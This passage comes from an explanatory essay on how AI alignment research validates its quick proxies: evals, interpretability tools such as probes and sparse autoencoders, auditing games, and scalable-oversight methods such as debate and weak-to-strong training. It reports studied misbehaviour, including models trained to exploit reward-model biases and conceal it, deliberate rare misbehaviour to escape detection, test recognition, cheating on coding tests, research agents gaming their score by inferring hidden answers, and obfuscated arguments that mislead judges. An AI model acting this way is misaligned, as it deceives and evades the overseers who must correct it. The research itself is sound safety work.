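These experiments show that researchers can learn something about their proxies without seeing the final outcome. Scores on the blackmail test predicted wider behaviour well when the training had nothing to do with blackmail, but poorly when the training imitated the test. Drug researchers similarly found that the same cholesterol reading could mean different things depending on how a drug had produced it. But the wider audit is still a simulation with an AI judge, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that it may not cover every dangerous situation.

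### A method that worked only on the nearest test

OpenAI tried a related method and got a much less encouraging result. Some researchers worry that models learn to misbehave from the many stories about dangerous AI on the internet, in which case stories about well-behaved AI might help. OpenAI took a model about the size of its o4-mini after the first stage of training and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the aligned action. It trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs that choose the misaligned action, and gave a third copy neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Researchers call the training on documents midtraining because it comes between the other two stages.

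On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the model trained on the good stories did best and the model trained on the bad stories did worst, as expected. The stories were based on some of these questions. The effect was smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were a little further from the training material.

On a varied set of chat evals, the model trained on stories of good behaviour and the one trained on stories of misbehaviour mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On one benchmark, the model trained on stories of misbehaviour behaved better than the one trained on stories of good behaviour. On longer tasks with tools, all three had about the same average score. OpenAI doesn't know why stories of misbehaviour should help, but suggests that they might make the issue more noticeable to a model, so that it learns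 good behaviour faster later.

The result is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic used different documents, which explained its principles in detail, and its later training rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the stories, and tried only one collection of them. In both studies, however, the test most like the training data gave too favourable a result. If OpenAI had run only the multiple-choice questions, it would have concluded that the method worked.

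### Eight weeks in a laboratory

An eval can measure something much closer to the real-world outcome if researchers are willing to wait for results. Companies worry that AI could help people with little training make biological weapons, and models do very well on written biology tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. The study concerns capability rather than alignment, but it shows how long a more valid eval can take.

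In a randomised trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

Active Site, which ran the trial, reports in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 steps, though the overall trend was not statistically significant. The trial had too few successes to rule out that AI helps, but the models' strong performance on written tests had not translated into a clear advantage in the laboratory.

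The trial ran from June to August 2025, and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026. By then Anthropic, for example, had replaced its mid-2025 models with Sonnet 4.5 and then Opus 4.5. Companies deciding whether to release a new model therefore had careful results only for older ones. They could run a written test on the new model the same day, but the trial gave them reason to question what a high score meant.

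### How far evals can be trusted

Evals are very fast and inexpensive to run. The planted saboteurs and the training experiments partly show how well evals predict behaviour, so the third premise is too strong as stated.

Researchers can also safely observe part of the behaviour that evals try to predict, because people use current models every day. Before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, its staff used early versions for ordinary programming, and an AI monitor checked about 10% of the model's actions. The monitor found very little concerning behaviour and no increase over earlier models. This check would probably have revealed a large gap between the model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use.

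Such checks are much weaker for rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every million tasks. A test with 52,000 prompts would have only about a 5% chance of catching it, while a company whose model handles ten million tasks a day would see about ten cases in that time. A model could also misbehave this rarely on purpose to escape detection. Sonnet 4.5 couldn't do this reliably when Anthropic instructed it to, and none of the models Anthropic tested succeeded when the simulated deployment had more than 1,000 tasks.

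The premise is strongest for models more capable than today's. Every check on evals so far has depended on people being able to read a transcript and tell whether the model behaved well. Leike expects that people will eventually be unable to understand what models are doing on many tasks, and he considers aligning such models an unsolved problem.

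## How interpretability results are checked

Interpretability may let people check a model even when they can't judge its work by reading it, because researchers can examine the computation behind an answer. But they usually have nothing to compare their findings with. A drug company eventually learns whether patients recovered, while nobody has a list of the concepts or goals inside a language model. Interpretability researchers have had to invent their own measures of progress, so one might expect the third premise, that nobody knows the predictive validity of alignment's fast proxies, to apply especially to their field.

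### One round of research

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot detects that a user is planning something harmful. They give it a set of prompts and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Every layer of the model produces a list of several thousand numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). The recording is exact, but a person can't tell what the numbers mean by reading them.

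The simplest tool for reading them is a linear probe. The researchers label some prompts as harmful and others as harmless, and a program finds a weight for each number in the list so that the weighted sum

score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*h*<sub>n</sub>

is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. Here the *h*s are the activations and the *w*s are the weights. A probe is quick to fit, but somebody has to know what to look for and supply labelled examples.

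A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small neural network that converts the list of activations into a much longer list, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original list from it. Researchers call the entries features, and one autoencoder may have more than 100,000 of them. Training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many features at once:

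loss = reconstruction error + λ × number of active features

The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Each number in the original list usually responds to many unrelated things, but researchers hope that if a few features are enough to describe any activation, each feature will stand for one concept, such as Russia or a question mark.

Another AI model then usually describes what each feature means, after reading texts on which the feature is strongly active, weakly active and inactive. To score the description, a model uses it to predict how active the feature will be on other texts, and researchers calculate the correlation between these predictions and the feature's actual activity.

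A feature can match its description and still have no effect on the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore alter the feature while the model is running and check whether the model's behaviour changes as they predicted, as Anthropic did when it suppressed Sonnet 4.5's apparent recognition of tests. Even a change in the expected direction can mislead. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a pattern of activity associated with honesty to make models more honest, and the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

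Finally, researchers can try the method on a practical task and compare it with simpler methods. The latencies below are rough and assume researchers already have a model and the data they need.

| Step | Latency | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record activations | Seconds to minutes | What the model computed | What the numbers mean |
| Fit a probe | Seconds to minutes | The activations contain the information | Whether the model uses it |
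| Train an autoencoder | Hours to weeks | A few features can nearly rebuild each activation | Whether the features match the model's own concepts |
| Describe a feature | Seconds to minutes | The description predicts when the feature is active | Whether the feature affects behaviour |
| Alter a feature | Minutes to hours | The feature affects behaviour | Side effects, and other meanings the feature may have |
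| Try a practical task | Days to months | The method helps with that task | Whether it helps with other tasks or future models |

### Lower error and readable features

The middle steps of this loop produce convenient scores. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, most studies of sparse autoencoders used proxies such as reconstruction error, and relatively few rigorously compared autoencoders with standard methods.

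Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team found designs with lower reconstruction error, but it could not tell what a lower error meant if it was still above zero, or how low the error had to be for the features to be useful. The researchers now think they would have progressed much faster if they had measured success on practical tasks.

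Readability was also an unreliable guide. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, imagine an autoencoder in which most features each respond to one particular pair of words, and the few others carry all the remaining information. If 96% of the features are easy to describe and score 0.9 for readability, and the other 4% score 0.1, the average is about 0.87. But if those 4% make up 50 of the 51 features active on a typical word, the average among active features is only about 0.12. Smith and colleagues recommend also weighting each feature's score by how often it is active.

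### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

In 2025 Smith and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Google's Gemma 2 chat model. They chose this task partly because they expected autoencoders to do well on it. An ordinary probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. They thought a probe restricted to a few meaningful features from an autoencoder would be less likely to do this, and so would handle unfamiliar prompts better.

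The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak (text meant to trick a model into complying), such as an instruction to play a character. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only for something innocent, such as its word count. The final test had 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different jailbreaks and different innocent requests.

The team scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the final test. The best single feature could not fit the training prompts. A probe using about 20 features did well on the training prompts and similar ones, but noticeably worse on the final test. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed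 only about half the gap.

One part of the experiment shows how reconstruction error can mislead. The team also fitted linear probes to the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. This lowered the score by only about 0.002 on new prompts of a familiar kind. On the final test it lowered the score by 0.048, so the probe misordered about one pair of prompts in twenty instead of about one in a thousand. The autoencoder had discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

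The comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders, because their features helped the team find a flaw in its data, and fixing it helped the linear probe too. All the questions in the data were harmless, so a probe could have done well just by detecting question marks. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can find such flaws about as well, and that adding autoencoders to a set of ordinary probes brought no consistent improvement.

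Smith and colleagues also came to doubt their original prediction. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might perform worse than a linear probe. They did not consider the result decisive by itself, but other groups had reported disappointing results on other tasks, such as making a model forget something. The team decided to do less research on autoencoders but to keep using them to explore data and puzzling behaviour.

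Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, an influential early paper on sparse autoencoders, appeared in October 2023. Researchers therefore had more than a year of quick feedback on reconstruction and readability before they learned how autoencoders compared, on a task like this, with a method that needs much less compute.

### Choosing practical tasks

Nanda and colleagues now ask researchers to start with a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. They then choose a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models, and ask whether success on it would convince them they were closer to the goal. Researchers who prefer to explore can do so for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then have to find a task that tests what they think they have learned.

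The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, the best method used a pattern found by comparing just two prompts, and autoencoders did not improve on it.

A practical task is still a proxy. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only open admissions such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions but still miss a model that deceives people more carefully.

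Judging interpretability by near-term tasks might also take resources away from basic research. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes that researchers can understand how AI systems work internally before the systems become overwhelmingly powerful. A method that eventually made this possible could perform worse than simple probes for years. Anyone who had judged the early work on the hepatitis C replicon by the number of drugs it found would have stopped it. Probes also have an advantage on tasks with labelled examples, because the labels specify what to look for, but alignment researchers also worry about faults that nobody has thought of, which can't be labelled in advance.

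Nanda and colleagues accept some of this. They can't rule out that ambitious work will succeed, and they consider autoencoders powerful tools for discovering the unexpected. But they want ambitious projects to face practical tests too, and they think people who understand a mechanism should be able to make a prediction that could fail, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively. This standard is fair for findings but harsh for a method that researchers are still building.

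### Hiding a flaw for others to find

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a flaw into a model, and a second group, which doesn't know what the flaw is, tries to find it. The game tests discovery, as ambitious researchers want, but the second group's answer can still be checked, because the first group knows what the flaw is.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a well-known game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to have a flaw. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes that training. The model first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate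 and lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

Three of the four teams discovered the hidden objective, but success depended heavily on access to the training data. When Bricken and colleagues later gave the same task to AI agents, a sparse autoencoder helped the agents succeed if it had been trained on data that included the invented documents, but they failed with one that had not. The autoencoder may have been mainly a complicated way of searching for those documents.

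People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI auditor, and gave it 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3. Each version had one of 14 flaws, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers planted each flaw in some versions by showing the model examples of the behaviour, and in others by training it on documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess.

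The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. Testing one tool took 896 investigations, with 16 on each model.

| Tools available to the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
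| Conversation, plus altering the model to be more honest | 22.3% |

In the two most successful setups shown, a second AI model wrote a varied set of texts or openings. When the auditor had to write its own, it did no better than with conversation alone, partly because it often didn't use the tool.

No tool that read or altered activations did as well as the best prompting tools, although some helped find particular flaws. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The auditor found this in 1 of 16 attempts by talking to the model, in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 of 16 by giving it texts to continue.

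How much a tool helped also depended on how the researchers had planted and hidden the flaw. The tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the flaw from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training. As with medical surrogates, one kind of test case is not enough, and Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on many kinds of flawed model. They don't know which kind has flaws most like those of future AI systems.

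Even this experiment relied on a faster proxy, because running hundreds of investigations after every small change to a tool was impractical. The researchers instead developed their tools using a quick check of whether the output contained useful clues. But some tools provided good clues that the auditor failed to use. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers needed to pass the tests. The autoencoder picked out features related to the format of programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

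Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave a clear trace in a small part of its activations, while a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. The auditor also knew that every model had a flaw. Some natural flaws, however, may be easier to find than those in AuditBench, because a model with a natural flaw has not necessarily been trained to conceal it.

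### Explanations that people can read

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. One language model receives an activation and writes a short description of it. A second model receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which the researchers measure as

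share recovered = 1 − (reconstruction error / variance of the activations)

Reconstruction is scored so that always guessing the average activation would get 0 and a perfect reconstruction would get 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. It would take much more computing power for the largest models.

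This score is another measure of reconstruction, and a description can score well without being true. The researchers therefore tested whether descriptions became more informative as the score rose, and found that they did on all five tests with known answers, though one result improved only from 83% to 86%. But the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly the same, and the quality of the writing declined.

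In one case, a description of a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Broad claims about a text's subject were more often true than specific ones, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Researchers can check claims about a text by reading it, but they have no similar way to check claims about what the model is thinking.

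Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as hypotheses and look for other evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had a naturally occurring flaw that sometimes made it answer English prompts in another language. In a conversation where it replied in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the first plausible clue. When the researchers changed the drink to champagne, the model still replied in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data, which supported the explanation independently of the descriptions.

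Nobody has an equivalent record of whether a model believes it is in a test, so the researchers could check only whether signs of suspicion in the descriptions changed as expected. As expected, these signs were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and tended to become less common when the researchers made a test more realistic. In 10 of 16 evals, the descriptions suggested suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those evals the model never mentioned a test. But in a blackmail test, the model wrote about its suspicions more often than they appeared in the descriptions, so the method missed some cases. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each transcript.

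With the new method, AI auditors could also find the hidden-objective model's objective without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. But the researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had already found the relevant concept, and descriptions from a later layer did not reveal it. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model might have to try many layers.

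### What a clean audit is worth

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding how neural networks work. Over the past year it has turned towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of studying how models think.

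One reason is that models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people may catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes. Another is the growing need to explain real misbehaviour, including attacks by AI models on real computer systems. These investigations often depend on the model's internal reasoning when it acted, and they give interpretability researchers naturally occurring cases to work on.

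Interpretability researchers can get a score quickly. A probe takes minutes and a new autoencoder may take days, but finding out whether a method is useful can take months. Methods also differ widely in how much compute they use. Probes need very little, while a natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, which makes it impractical to apply to every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

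Researchers knew little about predictive validity while they relied on reconstruction and readability. Auditing games now provide some evidence about it, but only for planted flaws. Researchers can safely alter a model's activations in a laboratory, and when they suspect a flaw they can often confirm it by provoking the behaviour or finding its cause in the training data. They have no comparable way to confirm that a model has no flaw, so the third premise is most convincing when an audit finds nothing.

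Suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious hidden flaw, and an audit finds none. On AuditBench's easiest models, the best tool found the flaw about 87% of the time. If a flaw in the new model would be as easy to find, and assuming no false alarms, the audit result lowers the chance of a flaw to about 3%. On the hardest models, the average success rate was 22%, which would lower the chance only to about 16%.

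## How scalable oversight is tested

When an audit can't rule out a hidden flaw, people can still judge a model by its work, as long as they can tell good work from bad. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of an AI system writing a big report on public policy or scientific experimentation. Readers who don't understand the science can't say whether the report is correct, so they can't train the system to write a better one. Scalable oversight aims to help them judge such work, usually by using other AI systems.

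Researchers can't directly measure progress on scalable oversight, because nobody can tell whether a new method of supervision improved the report if nobody can grade it. So they experiment on tasks that somebody can grade. Whether the third premise holds here depends on whether the results carry over to tasks that nobody can grade.

### Hiding the answers

A typical experiment starts with a task whose answers the researchers already know, such as a set of mathematics problems. They hide the answers from a weak supervisor, usually a small AI model but sometimes a person without the relevant expertise. The supervisor marks a stronger model's work or helps train that model, and the researchers then check the results against the hidden answers. The experiment is meant to imitate people supervising a future AI.

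In 2023 Burns and colleagues used this set-up to study weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weak model's answers. The result depends on three scores: the weak supervisor's own, the strong model's after learning from the supervisor, and the strong model's after learning from the true answers, which is the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (trained model's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

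Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the strong model gets 75% after learning from the supervisor, and the ceiling is 80%. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75. It would be 0 if the strong model only matched its supervisor, 1 if it did as well as if it had learned from the true answers, and negative if it did worse than its supervisor.

A small gap makes the PGR unreliable. An error of one point in the trained model's score changes the PGR by 0.05 if the gap is 20 percentage points, but by 0.25 if the gap is four. Researchers therefore look for two models far apart in ability.

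A student can outdo its teacher because it has already learned a lot. Suppose the teacher labels which of two chat replies is better, and gets 40% of the pairs wrong at random. Over thousands of pairs the true pattern is still visible, and a strong student may learn what makes a reply good more easily than it memorises the teacher's mistakes. But if the teacher always picks the longer reply, its mistakes also form a simple pattern, and the student may learn to pick longer replies instead.

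### Debate

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, who may be a person or another model. Researchers hope that lies will be harder to defend than the truth, because an opponent trying to win will look for the flaw in a false argument, and the judge then has to check only that flaw. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed.

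*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. But the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy look worse than it might be in practice. In some experiments, the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see, so debate may have helped mainly by getting the relevant lines quoted. Debate's advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too.

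Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed both complications. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic then says whether it agrees and argues for its view, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. The judge sees the whole problem and solution, and neither debater has to defend something it thinks is false. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, all with solutions that a program can check.

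Elasky and colleagues scored judges in a way that penalises approving everything. If 70% of the solutions were correct, a judge that approved them all would be 70% accurate but would score only about 41 out of 100. The last column below shows how much higher judges scored with debate than with consultancy.

| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from debate |
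|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 points |
| Coding | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 points |
| Coding | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 points |

The two results near zero could be due to chance. In the other three pairs, debate mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. This matters for training because rewarding a model for flawed work reinforces that kind of work.

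Among the coding pairs, debate helped only the one whose models were closest in ability, so the difference in ability between debater and judge doesn't explain the pattern. Even in that pair, the gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checks the critic's objections. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge did much less checking when there was a critic. Because the researchers had only five pairs, they treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

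They also recommend measuring both conditions before relying on debate. But developers can check whether a critic is better than a judge only on tasks with known answers, not on the work where they most need debate.

Letting the two sides answer each other did not measurably change the judge's score. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, so developers could save money by leaving out the rest. The results therefore also provide little evidence about the central idea of debate, that the truth tends to win a long argument. Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about AI, that current models become less accurate after a couple of turns, whereas people can argue for hours and make hundreds of points.

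Most of these experiments use AI judges, which may respond to debate differently from people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested both on debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. People benefited, especially those who had been less confident. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance. Results from only one of these models would have been misleading about the other, and perhaps about people.

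Engels and colleagues (2025), whose results Elasky and colleagues summarise, tested four kinds of oversight, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. For a given difference in skill, debate gave the weaker overseer the best chance of success. But all four worked less well as the system being overseen improved.

### Arguments too complicated to refute

Beth Barnes found the best-known weakness of debate at OpenAI, in experiments where people argued about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes looked for ways a dishonest debater could win, changed the rules to prevent them, and tried again. Irving describes these cycles as quick, and they continued until Barnes found a flaw that nobody could fix.

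The dishonest debater would make a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a mistake neither debater could find. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who knew of a mistake would point to it.

Irving says that researchers still have no good solution, and that the same problem could affect any other method in which AI systems help people judge AI systems. A model may be good at finding evidence for a claim but bad at finding evidence against it, even when that evidence is decisive. The judge would then reach the wrong conclusion even though nobody had hidden anything.

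Barnes's experiments are a good example of a fast feedback loop in conceptual research. They were useful mainly because each one could show that a plausible idea was wrong. Irving still expects the problem that stopped the experiments to matter for AI far more capable than any that existed then.

### Nine AI agents and one score

Weak-to-strong training has a single score, so AI agents can try to raise it by themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Such agents are called automated alignment researchers (AARs).

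The weak teacher was an open model from Alibaba with about half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and the student had about four billion. The gap in ability between them was large enough to be useful, and both were small enough that each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people had preferred.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents then took over, each in its own isolated computing environment, but they shared findings on a forum and could copy one another's code. An agent could submit its model's predictions any number of times and receive a PGR each time.

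After five more days and a total of 800 hours of work, the agents had reached a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000 in computing and model usage, or $22 per agent-hour.

Some of their methods were simple. One, which scored 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. Another, which scored 0.75, kept only the examples whose labels fitted well with how the student already grouped similar texts. Several of the directions that worked were ones the researchers had expected to fail.

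The agents did best when each began with a different, vague suggestion, such as trying interpretability tools or changing the weight given to each example. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the researchers' score. Having to follow a fixed sequence of steps made them less effective. Agents that could plan their own work often tested an idea with a small experiment before running a full one.

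### Gaming the PGR

The comparison with the two researchers needs some care because the agents could check their progress on the final test as many times as they wanted. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the final test more like a practice test. In the most extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting conditions, kept the one with the highest score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

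The agents also found ways to infer the hidden answers from the score. On a test with 1,000 two-choice questions and a gap of 20 percentage points between teacher and ceiling, changing one prediction changes the PGR by 0.005, and the direction of the change reveals the right answer. Agents used this trick on the five questions they were least certain about. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was very low, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

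In two other tasks, the agents had to judge whether proposed solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct, and they could score well without using the teacher. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common solution to a problem was usually right. In coding, agents wrote tests and ran the programs, or worked out which AI model had written each program and which models were more often right. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

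Wen and colleagues included some unfamiliar questions in the final test to catch methods that worked only on the training data. But in mathematics and coding, methods that exploited accidental patterns in the data also did well on the unfamiliar questions, presumably because those questions had the same patterns. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

### Trying the methods elsewhere

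The researchers tested the agents' two best methods from the chat task on mathematics and coding. The test allowed changes to settings but not to the methods themselves. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about twice the best result from the researchers' own methods. The second-best had a PGR of 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. It relied on the student's judgments before training, which were much less accurate for code.

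The method that did better on chat also did better on both of the other tasks. This is some evidence of predictive validity, but very little, because the comparison covers only two methods. The drop from 0.97 to 0.47 also shows that a nearly perfect score on one task doesn't mean a method has almost solved the general problem.

Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with the systems it uses to train its products. The method estimates how likely the teacher's label for each example is to be wrong, combines this estimate with the student's own prediction, and trains the student on the corrected labels. On the small models, its PGR was 0.78. On Sonnet 4, it improved the score on a held-out test by half a point, which could have been due to chance.

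Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe another with a PGR of 0.93 and report a best result of 0.97. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the best method would have worked. Wen and colleagues think they may have misapplied the method they tested. Before training, Sonnet 4 had only weak opinions about which reply was better, and they asked it to choose immediately between A and B instead of letting it reason first.

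Even so, the trial on Sonnet 4 was the closest to the method's real use, and it was the only one in which the method didn't clearly help. Anthropic suggests having agents work on several datasets at once so that they are less likely to exploit the details of one. Its researchers have since given agents a wider range of alignment problems.

### Tasks with no answer to hide

The usual experiments on scalable oversight now give results quickly and at moderate cost. They are also safe, because a small model that learns badly from a smaller one does no serious harm. But researchers can't observe whether people can supervise a more capable AI on work that people can't grade. Even if they tried this with a harmless system, they would have no answers to check the result against.

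There are reasons to doubt that tasks with hidden answers predict that outcome. Researchers choose tasks that somebody can grade, and those tasks may also be easier to supervise in other ways. The supervisors' mistakes may differ too. People make systematic errors on tasks that are hard to supervise. If a small model's errors are closer to random, a strong student may be able to ignore them but still learn people's errors.

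Longer or more intensive training can also expose weaknesses in a supervisor that a short experiment misses. In Irving's example from the board game Go, an AI that trains only against one opponent of fixed strength eventually learns moves that beat that opponent but are otherwise bad, and it then loses to stronger players. Similarly, a model that trains long enough on one judge's decisions may improve at first and later learn only to persuade that judge.

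Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic's scalable oversight research focused on studying hard-to-supervise tasks more directly for a good part of 2025 but made little progress. Leike doesn't know why, but his best guess is that reasoning doesn't help much on the tasks the team has labels for, so methods that improve the supervisor's reasoning don't affect the score.

If that guess is right, the tasks may be at fault and the methods may be better than they seem. For instance, people may have labelled these examples by quick impression, in which case careful thought wouldn't bring a model closer to the labels. But the methods may also not work on such tasks. A team that sees no improvement can't easily tell which explanation is right. Coding researchers are better off because they can read a benchmark's tests and find the mistakes.

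Leike sees two ways around the problem. One is to work on the parts of alignment that have a usable score, such as the PGR. The other is to write detailed grading criteria for the rest, have models optimise for them, and improve the criteria whenever the models find a way to cheat. This depends on people noticing the cheating, which they can still do as long as they understand the models' work.

Anthropic also hopes that success on gradable tasks will help with tasks that are harder to grade. If agents find a weak-to-strong method that works in many domains, researchers could use it to train models to evaluate less clearly defined work, such as plans for research projects. Those models could then help develop better methods. The results so far don't support relying on this, because a method that improves performance on one gradable task can worsen it on another. Researchers also couldn't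 measure the performance gap recovered (PGR) on a plan whose true quality is unknown.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026 Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of superhuman AI, at the ILIAD III conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Yudkowsky saying that aligning superhuman AI was probably beyond "current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving, who helped to invent debate as an oversight method and is now chief scientist of the alignment research organisation Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

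Yudkowsky's pessimism rests on more than the weaknesses of any one oversight method. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, argues that AI will not stop at human ability and that superhuman systems are very likely to pursue the wrong goals. It points out that within about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. If AI research went the same way, experiments on models that people can still supervise might soon be of little use. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like the field's current understanding or methods.

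In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving acknowledged that no current method definitely works at scale, and that researchers can't yet prove that scalable oversight would work, even in a simplified mathematical setting. All the evidence comes from models that are still worse than people in many ways, and Irving expects that something important may change once they are better. Irving also thinks that superhuman AI could arrive within two or three years and that companies should already be slowing down.

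Irving's strongest reason for continuing is that researchers can study some features of superhuman AI before it exists. They can design a small experiment around one expected obstacle, or describe the obstacle mathematically, and then look for a training method that overcomes it. This can work at least for finding problems, since Barnes discovered obfuscated arguments by studying human debaters, before anyone had a superhuman model. Irving also hopes that alignment may not have to be perfect. A model that behaves well enough might help to train a better successor, which could do the same, though one that behaves too badly might make matters worse.

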